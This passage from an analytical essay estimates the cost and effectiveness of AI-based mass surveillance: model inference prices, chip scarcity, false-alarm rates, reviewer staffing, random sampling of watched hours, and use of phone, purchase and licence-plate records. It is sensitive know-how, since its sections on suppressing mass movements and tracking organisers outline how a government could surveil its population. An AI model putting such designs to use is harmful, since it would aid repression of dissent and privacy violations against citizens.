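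Benchmarks can also exaggerate the fall in price if models have seen the questions during training. Zhu found patterns consistent with this in six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Excluding those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but the estimated fall in price was much slower under two of Zhu's three methods. The estimated yearly fall ranged from 29 to 59 percent, depending on the method and the benchmarks.

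The limited evidence from beyond text also points to a slower fall in prices than Patel forecasts. Zhu cites a price index from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that combines several kinds of AI model. It fell about 80 percent between March 2023 and January 2025, or 2.4-fold a year. But image models have a source of savings that text models lack. If a new encoder could describe an image in 250 tokens instead of 1,000 without losing important detail, the cost would fall fourfold at once.

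A direct test would track the price of the cheapest model that could recognise, say, 87 percent of the abnormal videos in a surveillance collection. It would use new videos each year so that developers couldn't train on them.

### Scarce chips and rising demand

The threshold dates assume that the operator can buy as much computing as it wants at the posted price. A company that rents a few thousand chips hardly affects the market, but sampled watching would take 40 percent of all the AI chips sold so far.

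Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis discusses a similar case in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He puts the basic cost of computing at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year. Almost anyone can earn more than that by running an open model, so other buyers won't readily give up their chips. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt per year to get about 70 percent of the world's computing in 2028.

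| Price per megawatt per year | 20 million chips (22 GW) | 40 million chips (44 GW) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $15 million | $28 to $41 per person | $55 to $83 per person |
| $25 million to $50 million | $69 to $138 per person | $138 to $275 per person |

The larger number of chips allows for keeping notes and reviewing the past hour. At scarcity prices, this fuller version of sampled watching would cost between nearly all of Bostrom's $140 and twice that amount. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt, according to Dylan Patel, so it could outbid a government that offered less. The government might seize the chips instead, but their users would then bear the cost.

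High prices should eventually increase supply. Dwarkesh Patel calculates that about $6 billion of investment in chip factories can produce a gigawatt of chips every year, and that each gigawatt now earns about $100 billion a year. Dylan Patel agrees that such returns will make manufacturers expand, but expects the signal to take years to reach every supplier. The most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML, which needs mirrors from Carl Zeiss in Germany. Dylan Patel still expects ASML to produce only about 100 of these machines a year by 2030.

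Ordinary demand may grow faster than supply. If demand for tokens kept growing tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, as Epoch AI estimated in May 2026, demand would almost triple relative to supply every year. Meta's 85,000 employees reportedly used 60 trillion tokens in one month, about as many as it would take to listen to 100 million people.

Much of this growth comes from agents that write software. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that an agent's coding task uses about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat of several exchanges about code. In October, Epoch AI reported that the value, at list prices, of coding agents' work for OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling roughly every month.

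Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. A monitoring system that used a small model would also cost more to run, because small and large models run on the same chips. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of renting an H100 chip on a one-year contract rose 38 percent, enough to offset most of a year's gain in chip performance per dollar.

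The shortage may not be so severe. Epoch AI didn't know how large the models behind the demand figures were, so a tenfold increase in tokens might mean a much smaller increase in computing. Small models also keep improving, so they can do more of the work that once needed large ones. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open models. That suggests the choice of model will matter more to an operator than the total number of chips.

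### Spending the savings on better surveillance

Even if prices fall as quickly as Patel expects, an operator might not spend less. AI customers have mostly used falling prices to buy better models. On OpenRouter, the average price developers paid per token fell by only 17 percent a year, while the price of a given capability fell by 71 percent. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model through their benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and generated longer chains of reasoning.

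An operator could easily spend several years of savings on improvements to sampled watching. The last column of the table shows how long prices would have to fall at the 3.45-fold rate to offset the cost of each improvement.

| Improvement | Increase in inference cost | Years of falling prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each image | 6 times | 1.4 |
| One image every second instead of every ten | 10 times | 1.9 |
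| Claude Fable 5.2 instead of GPT-6 Luna | 80 times | 3.5 |
| All three | 4,800 times | 6.8 |

An operator's need for these improvements depends on whom it is watching. A ruler who only needed to know which officials met in private could keep the cheapest system and save the money. Bostrom's system would have to stop people who might use capable models themselves to plan ways around the cameras, so its operator might have to keep upgrading just to catch the same share of attackers.

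### The costs that remain

Inference is only one of five parts of the total:

*total cost = sensors + networks + storage + inference + staff*

If only inference gets cheaper, the total cost can't fall below the combined cost of the other four parts. The table gives the estimated cost of each part per person per year.

| Part | Listening | Sampled watching | Continuous watching |
|---|---|---|---|
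| Sensors | $10 | $33 | $33 |
| Networks | $4 | $21 | $210 |
| Storage | $0.05 | $0.30 | $3 |
| Staff | $16 | $16 | $16 |
| Total without inference | $30 | $70 | $262 |
| Inference today | $0.73 | $315 | $3,154 |
| Total today | $31 | $386 | $3,416 |

Only the inference row comes directly from a list price, and even that assumes 1,000 tokens per image. The other rows depend on these assumptions:

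- For listening, the operator gives a $100 phone to everyone without one. For watching, each person wears a $100 tag that lasts three years, although continuous watching would need a bigger battery and probably a more expensive tag.
- Mobile data costs 40 cents per gigabyte, and Wi-Fi carries five-sixths of the recordings for free.
- The operator keeps recordings for 30 days on disks that last five years. Servers and buildings double the cost of the disks.
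- One staff member for every 1,000 people costs $16,000 a year, about the world's average output per person. This is a placeholder, since the real number would depend on how many alerts the system produced.

Cheaper inference would save almost nothing on listening, where inference makes up only 2 percent of the total cost. Inference makes up more than four-fifths of the cost of sampled watching, so that total would fall quickly at first as inference prices dropped.

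| Times cheaper each year | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | Total reaches $140 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $386 | $102 | $73 | $71 | $70 | 0.7 years |
| 5 | $386 | $133 | $83 | $73 | $71 | 0.9 years |
| 3.45 | $386 | $162 | $97 | $78 | $73 | 1.2 years |
| 1.67 | $386 | $260 | $184 | $139 | $111 | 3.0 years |
| 1.49 | $386 | $282 | $212 | $166 | $134 | 3.8 years |

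At the 3.45-fold rate, the whole system would cost less than $140 per person in early 2028. The total would almost stop falling a year or two later. By the end of 2029, free inference would save only another $8.

With less favourable assumptions, sampled watching would stay close to the threshold or above it even if inference were free. If the tag cost $300, the total without inference would be $137, which leaves $3 for inference. If mobile networks had to carry all the images, as they might in countries where few homes have a fixed line, the total would be $175. If the operator needed as many staff per citizen as the Stasi had, not counting informers, the total would be $143.

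Continuous watching would cost more than $140 even if inference were free, because sending the images would cost $210. Mobile data is also getting cheaper, though much more slowly than AI. Traffic has grown about sevenfold in seven years, so if operators' revenue had stayed flat, the price per gigabyte would have fallen by about 25 percent a year. At that rate, the total without inference would take about three years to fall to $140.

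More efficient models could also reduce the network cost by letting the tag interpret images itself. A two-billion-parameter filter that checked an image every second would use about 48 watt-hours a day, almost ten times what a small tag's battery holds. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, an equally good filter would need less than 2 watt-hours a day after three years. The tag could then send only the most suspicious 1 percent of images, and the total for continuous watching without data-centre inference would fall from $262 to about $55. The camera would still use most of the battery, so the wearer would have to carry a heavier tag or charge it during the day.

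## False alarms, staff and selective watching

The totals above include $16 per person for staff, which pays for one worker per 1,000 people, or 8 million worldwide. Whether that is enough depends mainly on how many alerts the workers have to handle. Most alerts would be false, because almost nobody does the things an operator most wants to stop.

### Why rare acts produce mostly false alerts

The base rate is the share of people who are doing what the operator is looking for. The false-positive rate is the share of everyone else whom the software flags by mistake. Together with the detection rate, the share of real cases that the software flags, they determine how many alerts are real:

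*share of alerts that are real = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)*

Suppose the software detects 99 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent people. If one person in a hundred is cheating on their taxes, it flags 79 million cheats and 8 million innocent people, so 91 percent of the alerts are real. If equally accurate software looks for Bostrom's attackers, who are one person in a million, it flags 7,920 attackers and 8 million innocent people, so only about one alert in 1,000 is real. For half of these alerts to be real, the software could wrongly flag at most about one innocent person in a million.

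Software that runs all day has many chances to make mistakes. Eight billion people awake for 16 hours a day add up to 128 billion waking hours. At one alert per 10,000 hours, the system would produce 12.8 million alerts a day, or one per person about every 20 months. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each alert can check 96 in an eight-hour shift. The table is based on a five-day week and the same $16,000 a year per worker as the earlier totals.

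| One alert per | Alerts per day | Reviewers on duty each day | Reviewers employed | Yearly cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 waking hours | 12.8 million | 133,000 | 187,000 | $0.37 |
| 1,000 waking hours | 128 million | 1.3 million | 1.9 million | $3.70 |
| 100 waking hours | 1.28 billion | 13 million | 19 million | $37 |
| 16 waking hours (one a day) | 8 billion | 83 million | 117 million | $233 |

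If the 8 million staff did nothing but review alerts, they could handle about one for every 230 hours that a monitored person is awake. The most selective model in the test on single crime images would have raised about six false alarms per person per day for each type of crime. Reviewing the false alarms for just one type would take 700 million employees, about a fifth of the world's workers.

Reviewers would also see very few real cases. Suppose each of Bostrom's 8,000 attackers does one visibly suspicious thing a week and the software flags every one. With 12.8 million alerts a day, one in 11,200 is real, so a reviewer sees a real one about every five months. With 1.28 billion alerts a day, a reviewer sees one every 45 years. People who search for something that almost never appears tend to miss it when it does. To counter this, some airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays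 their screeners check, and an operator could insert fake alerts in the same way.

### False alarms in systems that police already use

Face recognition has the lowest measured rates of false alarms. In London, cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a list of people the police want to find. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than 3 million faces in a year. Officers stopped six of the ten people and spoke to each for less than five minutes. Eight of the ten were from black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, though the police said the sample was too small to show a bias.

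The error rate depends heavily on whether police divide false alerts by faces scanned or by total alerts. In a five-month trial in Western Australia, nine alerts were wrong. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) points out that this was 0.00065 percent of the 1.38 million faces scanned but 3 percent of the 292 alerts. The second figure matters more to the officers who respond to alerts.

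The number of wanted people who pass the cameras matters at least as much as the software. During a pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* reports one arrest every 35 minutes, which implies about 100 hours of use. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a £320,000 trial by London's rail police that scanned more than 500,000 faces and led to one false match and no arrests.

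If everyone in the world passed ten such cameras a day, the London and Australian error rates would produce between 270,000 and 520,000 false alerts a day. Checking them would take fewer than 6,000 reviewers a day. But the number would grow with the length of the watchlist, since each extra face adds another chance of a false match. The published rates leave out wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise. A watchlist also would not flag a first-time attacker whom nobody suspects.

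Software that looks for events instead of known faces raises far more useless alerts. One example is the gunshot detector, which two American cities have audited. ShotSpotter uses microphones on buildings and street poles, and its staff listen to each suspected shot before alerting the police. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that police responded to 940 alerts in June 2023 and confirmed 122 shootings. Officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each alert they couldn't confirm and 20 on each one they judged unfounded, or 427 hours in all. In Chicago, police found evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of 50,176 alerts, according to the city inspector general's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021).

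SoundThinking disputes this way of counting. Its *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that an alert is itself evidence of gunfire, even if officers find nothing at the scene. New York's police similarly say they may confirm some shootings later. Both points are reasonable, so the true share of false alerts is unknown. This uncertainty makes little difference to staffing, because officers who find nothing have still spent the half hour.

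The New York contract also uses a poor measure of ShotSpotter's performance, because false alerts raise the score. The score is the number of alerts the company sends divided by the sum of those alerts and the shootings it misses. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts and missed or wrongly dismissed 30 shootings, for a score of 78 percent. Another 165 false alerts would have raised the score to the contract's target of 90 percent. In the months the auditors sampled, at most a fifth of alerts citywide were confirmed shootings. If that share applied to the 105 Manhattan alerts, the system detected about 21 shootings and missed or wrongly dismissed 30.

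France tested software meant to detect events such as intrusions, crowding and abandoned bags in footage from ordinary security cameras. The trial ran mainly around the 2024 Olympics and used about 800 cameras at its largest. According to the official evaluation, published by Vie publique, a French government information site, the railway company SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects during the Games. Of these, 168 were false, often because the software had mistaken station furniture or puddles for luggage. Another 81 correctly identified objects that nobody needed to investigate, such as cleaning equipment, and the remaining 21 were useful.

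At the Cannes film festival, 17 cameras raised 37,194 alarms. Operators handled 25,639 of them, and none required sending an officer. If the cameras ran for all 12 days of the festival, each raised an average of about 180 alarms a day. The software mistook outstretched arms and nose-scratching for signs of a gun, and missed some guns that police officers were carrying. Later tests in Cannes went better, after technicians spent longer adjusting the settings and moved some cameras.

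Text monitoring in American schools gives some idea of what listening might produce. Gaggle is software that checks what pupils write on school accounts. In ten months it sent more than 1,200 alerts to schools in Lawrence, Kansas, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them nonissues, according to Fortune (2025). Over 200 came from homework. In another district, about 10 percent of pupils triggered an alert within a year, as did about 25 percent at its arts school, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*.

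If listening produced one alert a year for every ten people, 23,000 reviewers on duty could handle the whole world's alerts. The real number of alerts would probably be much higher, because a school account contains only a small part of what a pupil says.

| System | Alerts | Real or useful alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, Western Australia | 292 | 283 correct matches | 97% |
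| School text monitoring, Lawrence | Over 1,200 | About 400 that officials took seriously | About a third |
| Crowd, traffic and fire alerts, Paris police | 431 | 55 of operational interest | 13% |
| Gunshot detection, New York, June 2023 | 940 | 122 confirmed shootings | 13% |
| Gunshot detection, Chicago | 50,176 | 4,556 with evidence of a gun crime | 9% |
| Abandoned objects, SNCF | 270 | 21 useful | 8% |
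| All alerts, Paris public transport (RATP), Olympics | 2,085 | 14 useful | 0.7% |
| Cannes film festival | 37,194 | None needing an officer | 0% |

*Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), a French Senate summary, counts only eight occasions in the whole trial when an alert sent someone into the field. The senators add that this isn't the only measure of success, and that the software could contribute less because of the huge police presence at the Games. All the organisations that used the software wanted to keep it.

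The French trial tested software that recognises a short list of events. Vision-language models should make fewer crude mistakes, since most can distinguish a bench from a suitcase. But attempts at mass murder are far rarer than any event in the table, so a system for detecting Bostrom's attackers would need a much lower false-positive rate for even the same share of its alerts to be real.

### Using stronger models to review alerts

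A better model could review the alerts. If it examined 100 images from before and after each alert and wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning, each review would cost about $1.00 with Claude Fable 5.2 and 25 cents with GPT-6 Sol at list prices. A human reviewer paid $16,000 a year costs 64 cents per alert. If model prices fall 3.45-fold a year, Fable will be cheaper than the human in about four months. Having Fable review every alert would cost 58 cents per person per year at one alert per 10,000 waking hours, or $58 at one per 100.

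Several checks in a row can overcome a very low base rate, as long as each uses different evidence. Before any checks, the odds that a given person is one of Bostrom's attackers are one to a million. A filter that flags 99 percent of attackers and 0.1 percent of innocent people improves the odds 990-fold, to about one to 1,000. A second check that flags 90 percent of the remaining attackers but only 0.9 percent of the remaining innocent people improves the odds another 100-fold, to one to ten, and a third, equally accurate check raises them to ten to one. Police could then investigate everyone still flagged. But the three checks together would miss 20 percent of the attackers, or about 1,600 of the 8,000.

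The checks are much less effective if they make the same mistakes, which is likely when two models learned from similar data and look at the same images. If the models' errors were independent, the second check would reduce 8 million false alerts to 72,000. If the second model also flagged a fifth of the false alerts, 1.6 million would remain. A larger model wouldn't help with the pharmacist's packet if no image showed what was in it.

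Using one model everywhere would also repeat its mistakes everywhere at once. If the model misclassified a popular new kitchen gadget as part of a bomb, it could raise millions of false alerts on the same morning. It would also miss everyone who made a weapon by a method it failed to recognise. An operator could reduce this risk by using models from different developers and having people check a random sample of the results.

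Human reviewers make different mistakes from the machine, but they may just trust its results. British police inspectors found that some investigators relied too heavily on face-recognition matches and made too few checks of their own, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). Some didn't know they had to make further enquiries before acting on a match.

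### The cost of sending someone

In Bostrom's scheme, an officer can first speak to the wearer through the tag, which costs little more than the review. A visit that takes New York's 32 minutes costs about $8 for two officers on the same $16,000 a year, not counting travel or vehicles. At the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani used for American agents, it costs $53.

At one alert per 10,000 waking hours, visiting the subject of every alert would occupy 1.7 million police officers each day. If reviewers dismissed 99 percent of the alerts first, 17,000 officers would be enough. At one alert per 100 waking hours, police would still have to make 12.8 million visits a day after the same review, nearly all to innocent people.

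A system that has to stop attacks within minutes also needs officers close to everyone, however few alerts there are. Suppose every inhabited place has a two-person patrol within 10 kilometres by road, and one patrol can cover 200 square kilometres. If about half the world's land outside Antarctica is inhabited, that would take 325,000 patrols. Staffing them around the clock would require 2.7 million officers and cost $5.50 per person per year. Existing police could fill many of these posts, mainly in cities, but large rural areas would need new officers.

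| One alert per | Human review | Visits after 1% of alerts | Patrols on standby | Total per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 waking hours | $0.37 | $0.05 | $5.50 | $6 |
| 1,000 waking hours | $3.70 | $0.50 | $5.50 | $10 |
| 100 waking hours | $37 | $4.80 | $5.50 | $48 |
| 16 waking hours (one a day) | $233 | $30 | $5.50 | $269 |

The $16 for staff would therefore be enough at one alert per 1,000 waking hours, but the operator would need three times as much at one per 100. At that higher rate, sampled watching would still cost about $100 per person if inference were free, which is within Bostrom's $140. At one alert per person per day, staff alone would cost almost twice the $140.

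### Watching at random

An operator may not need to watch everyone all the time. In the late 18th century, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon, a circular prison with cells around a central tower. An inspector in the tower could see into any cell without being seen. Because prisoners couldn't tell when they were being watched, Bentham expected them to behave as if they always were, so one inspector could control many prisoners.

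The same idea works for people who weigh up risks. A chance of punishment deters them if the chance multiplied by the penalty is greater than what they expect to gain. They must know about the system but not when they are being watched. If a tag transmitted only while someone was watching, its wearer could tell by detecting the radio signal. The tag could instead record everything and later upload hours chosen at random, but the operator would then see the recordings too late to intervene during the event.

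Random watching also catches people who aren't deterred. If the operator watches a share *p* of all hours, and a plan involves *n* hours of visibly suspicious activity, the chance of seeing at least one of them is

*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

| Share of hours watched | 10 visible hours | 100 visible hours | 500 visible hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
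| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Watching 1 percent of hours at one image a second, instead of all of them, would cut the annual inference cost per person from $3,154 to about $32 and the number of H100-equivalents needed from 202 million to 2 million. Everyone would still have to wear a tag, since otherwise people would know when nobody could see them. With sensors, networks, storage and $16 for staff, the total would be about $83 per person per year, compared with $3,416 for watching every hour.

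The formula assumes that the operator picks each hour independently and that the model recognises every suspicious hour it sees. Neither is likely to be quite true:

- If the operator picks whole days instead of single hours, and the 100 visible hours fall on ten days, the chance of detection drops from 63 to 10 percent.
- If the model recognises a suspicious hour only 30 percent of the time, the chance for 100 hours drops to 26 percent, and for 500 hours to 78 percent.
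- If the model never recognises the methods that 30 percent of attackers use, it can't catch more than 70 percent of them, however many hours the operator watches.
- If attackers do most of their work where no sensor can see it, or disguise it as something ordinary, a plan with 100 visible hours may become one with ten.

Random watching is much better at finding groups than individuals, because every member adds hours that the operator might pick. If 50 people hold a two-hour meeting and the operator picks each person's hours separately, the operator has 100 chances to detect the meeting. After four such meetings, the operator has a 98 percent chance of having recorded at least one hour. Someone who works alone for ten hours has a 90 percent chance of not being recorded.

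Bostrom sets a far stricter standard, policing good enough to make it "virtually impossible for any individual or small group" to carry out illegal acts of the worst kind. If each of his 8,000 attackers had 100 visible hours, watching 1 percent of hours would miss about 2,900 attackers. With 500 visible hours each, it would still miss about 50. To miss only one attacker on average with 100 visible hours each, the operator would have to watch about 9 percent of all hours and recognise every suspicious hour it watched. Inference would then cost $271 per person.

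### Location, purchases and licence plates

Phone companies, banks and shops already keep records of where people go and what they buy. A day of one person's movements and purchases might fit in 300 tokens once software has reduced it to a list of places, times and items. Processing these daily lists for everyone in the world would cost $88 million a year with GPT-6 Luna, about one cent per person, or $7 billion with Fable 5.2. The operator would also have to obtain and combine the records, and would miss people who pay in cash or have no phone.

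Governments often buy such records or demand them. The surveillance news digest *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (Crow's Nest, 2026) links to a report that the US immigration agency ICE has paid AT&T millions of dollars for phone records. California's governor vetoed a bill to ban sales of precise location data, according to *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (Crow's Nest, 2026).

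Licence-plate readers also record the movements of cars. The largest American network belongs to Flock, which charges roughly $3,000 a year per camera. If it has about 100,000 cameras, the network costs some $300 million a year, or less than $1 per American. Police can search it for a plate, a type of car or a description of a person. *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that US Customs and Border Protection uses AI to look for "suspicious" driving patterns in plate records and has cars stopped as a result. Taking a back road or driving at odd hours could be enough to get a car stopped.

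Laperruque finds no real evidence that these cameras have caused large falls in crime. Crime fell after the pandemic in places with and without them. Dozens of officers have used the network to follow partners and acquaintances. Dozens of cities have cancelled their contracts with Flock, and the company has cut the standard time it keeps data to one week. That limit would not affect a system that analysed each car's movements as they happened.

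Mass-collected records have been of little use for finding rare attackers. After the Snowden leaks, the NSA struggled to give Congress examples of how they had helped. Ball writes that, after spending billions of dollars, the agency could point only to a single $8,500 donation to al-Shabab, a Somali terrorist group. An attacker who works alone has no accomplices for investigators to trace, and may buy nothing unusual.

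| Method | Yearly cost per person | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading location and purchase records | $0.01 to $0.90, plus access | Meetings, contacts, unusual purchases | Cash, people without phones, conversations |
| Licence-plate network at Flock's American density | About $1 | Journeys by car | Everyone who isn't in a car |
| Listening | $31 | Conversations | Silent work, writing, people away from a phone |
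| Continuous watching of 1% of hours | $83 | Long plans and groups | Short plans by one person |
| Sampled watching | $386 | Most activities that last a minute or more | Brief acts, details of handiwork |
| Continuous watching | $3,416 | Nearly everything visible | Whatever the model fails to recognise |

### Mass movements and lone attackers

The cheap methods are probably enough for a ruler who wants to prevent mass opposition. A movement needs thousands of people to talk, travel and meet, so it can't succeed in secret. The ruler may need to identify only a few hundred organisers, and phone records can show whom other members call and where they gather. Ball describes how a government could match protesters' accounts with purchased data and use AI-run personas to enter their chat groups. He argues that existing models could do this.

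False alarms are also a smaller problem for such a ruler, who may be content to frighten innocent people. A democratic police force has to answer to courts and newspapers when it detains them. Surveillance can spread to critics in democracies too. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) links to a report that a police intelligence centre in Orange County told officers to monitor people who opposed Flock's cameras.

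Information can't replace force once a movement is large enough. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig despite the Stasi's files. According to the same issue of Crow's Nest, French police are now using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters, but only after the riots. A ruler would therefore have to use the records early, while the organisers were still few enough to arrest.

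None of the cheap methods can stop every lone attacker. Even continuous monitoring would do so only if the model detected each threat, the reviewers believed the alert and the police arrived in time. For some dangers, controlling access to materials and equipment would be more practical. Bostrom himself suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some biological laboratories, and having a few closely supervised companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a machine to make it.

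If one million people worked in such places, watching them continuously would cost about $3.4 billion a year, compared with $27 trillion for everyone. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of innocent people would flag 1,000 of these workers instead of 8 million people, few enough for police to investigate each one. But selective watching works only if an attack requires something that few people can get, so it would not help against a weapon that anyone could make in a kitchen.
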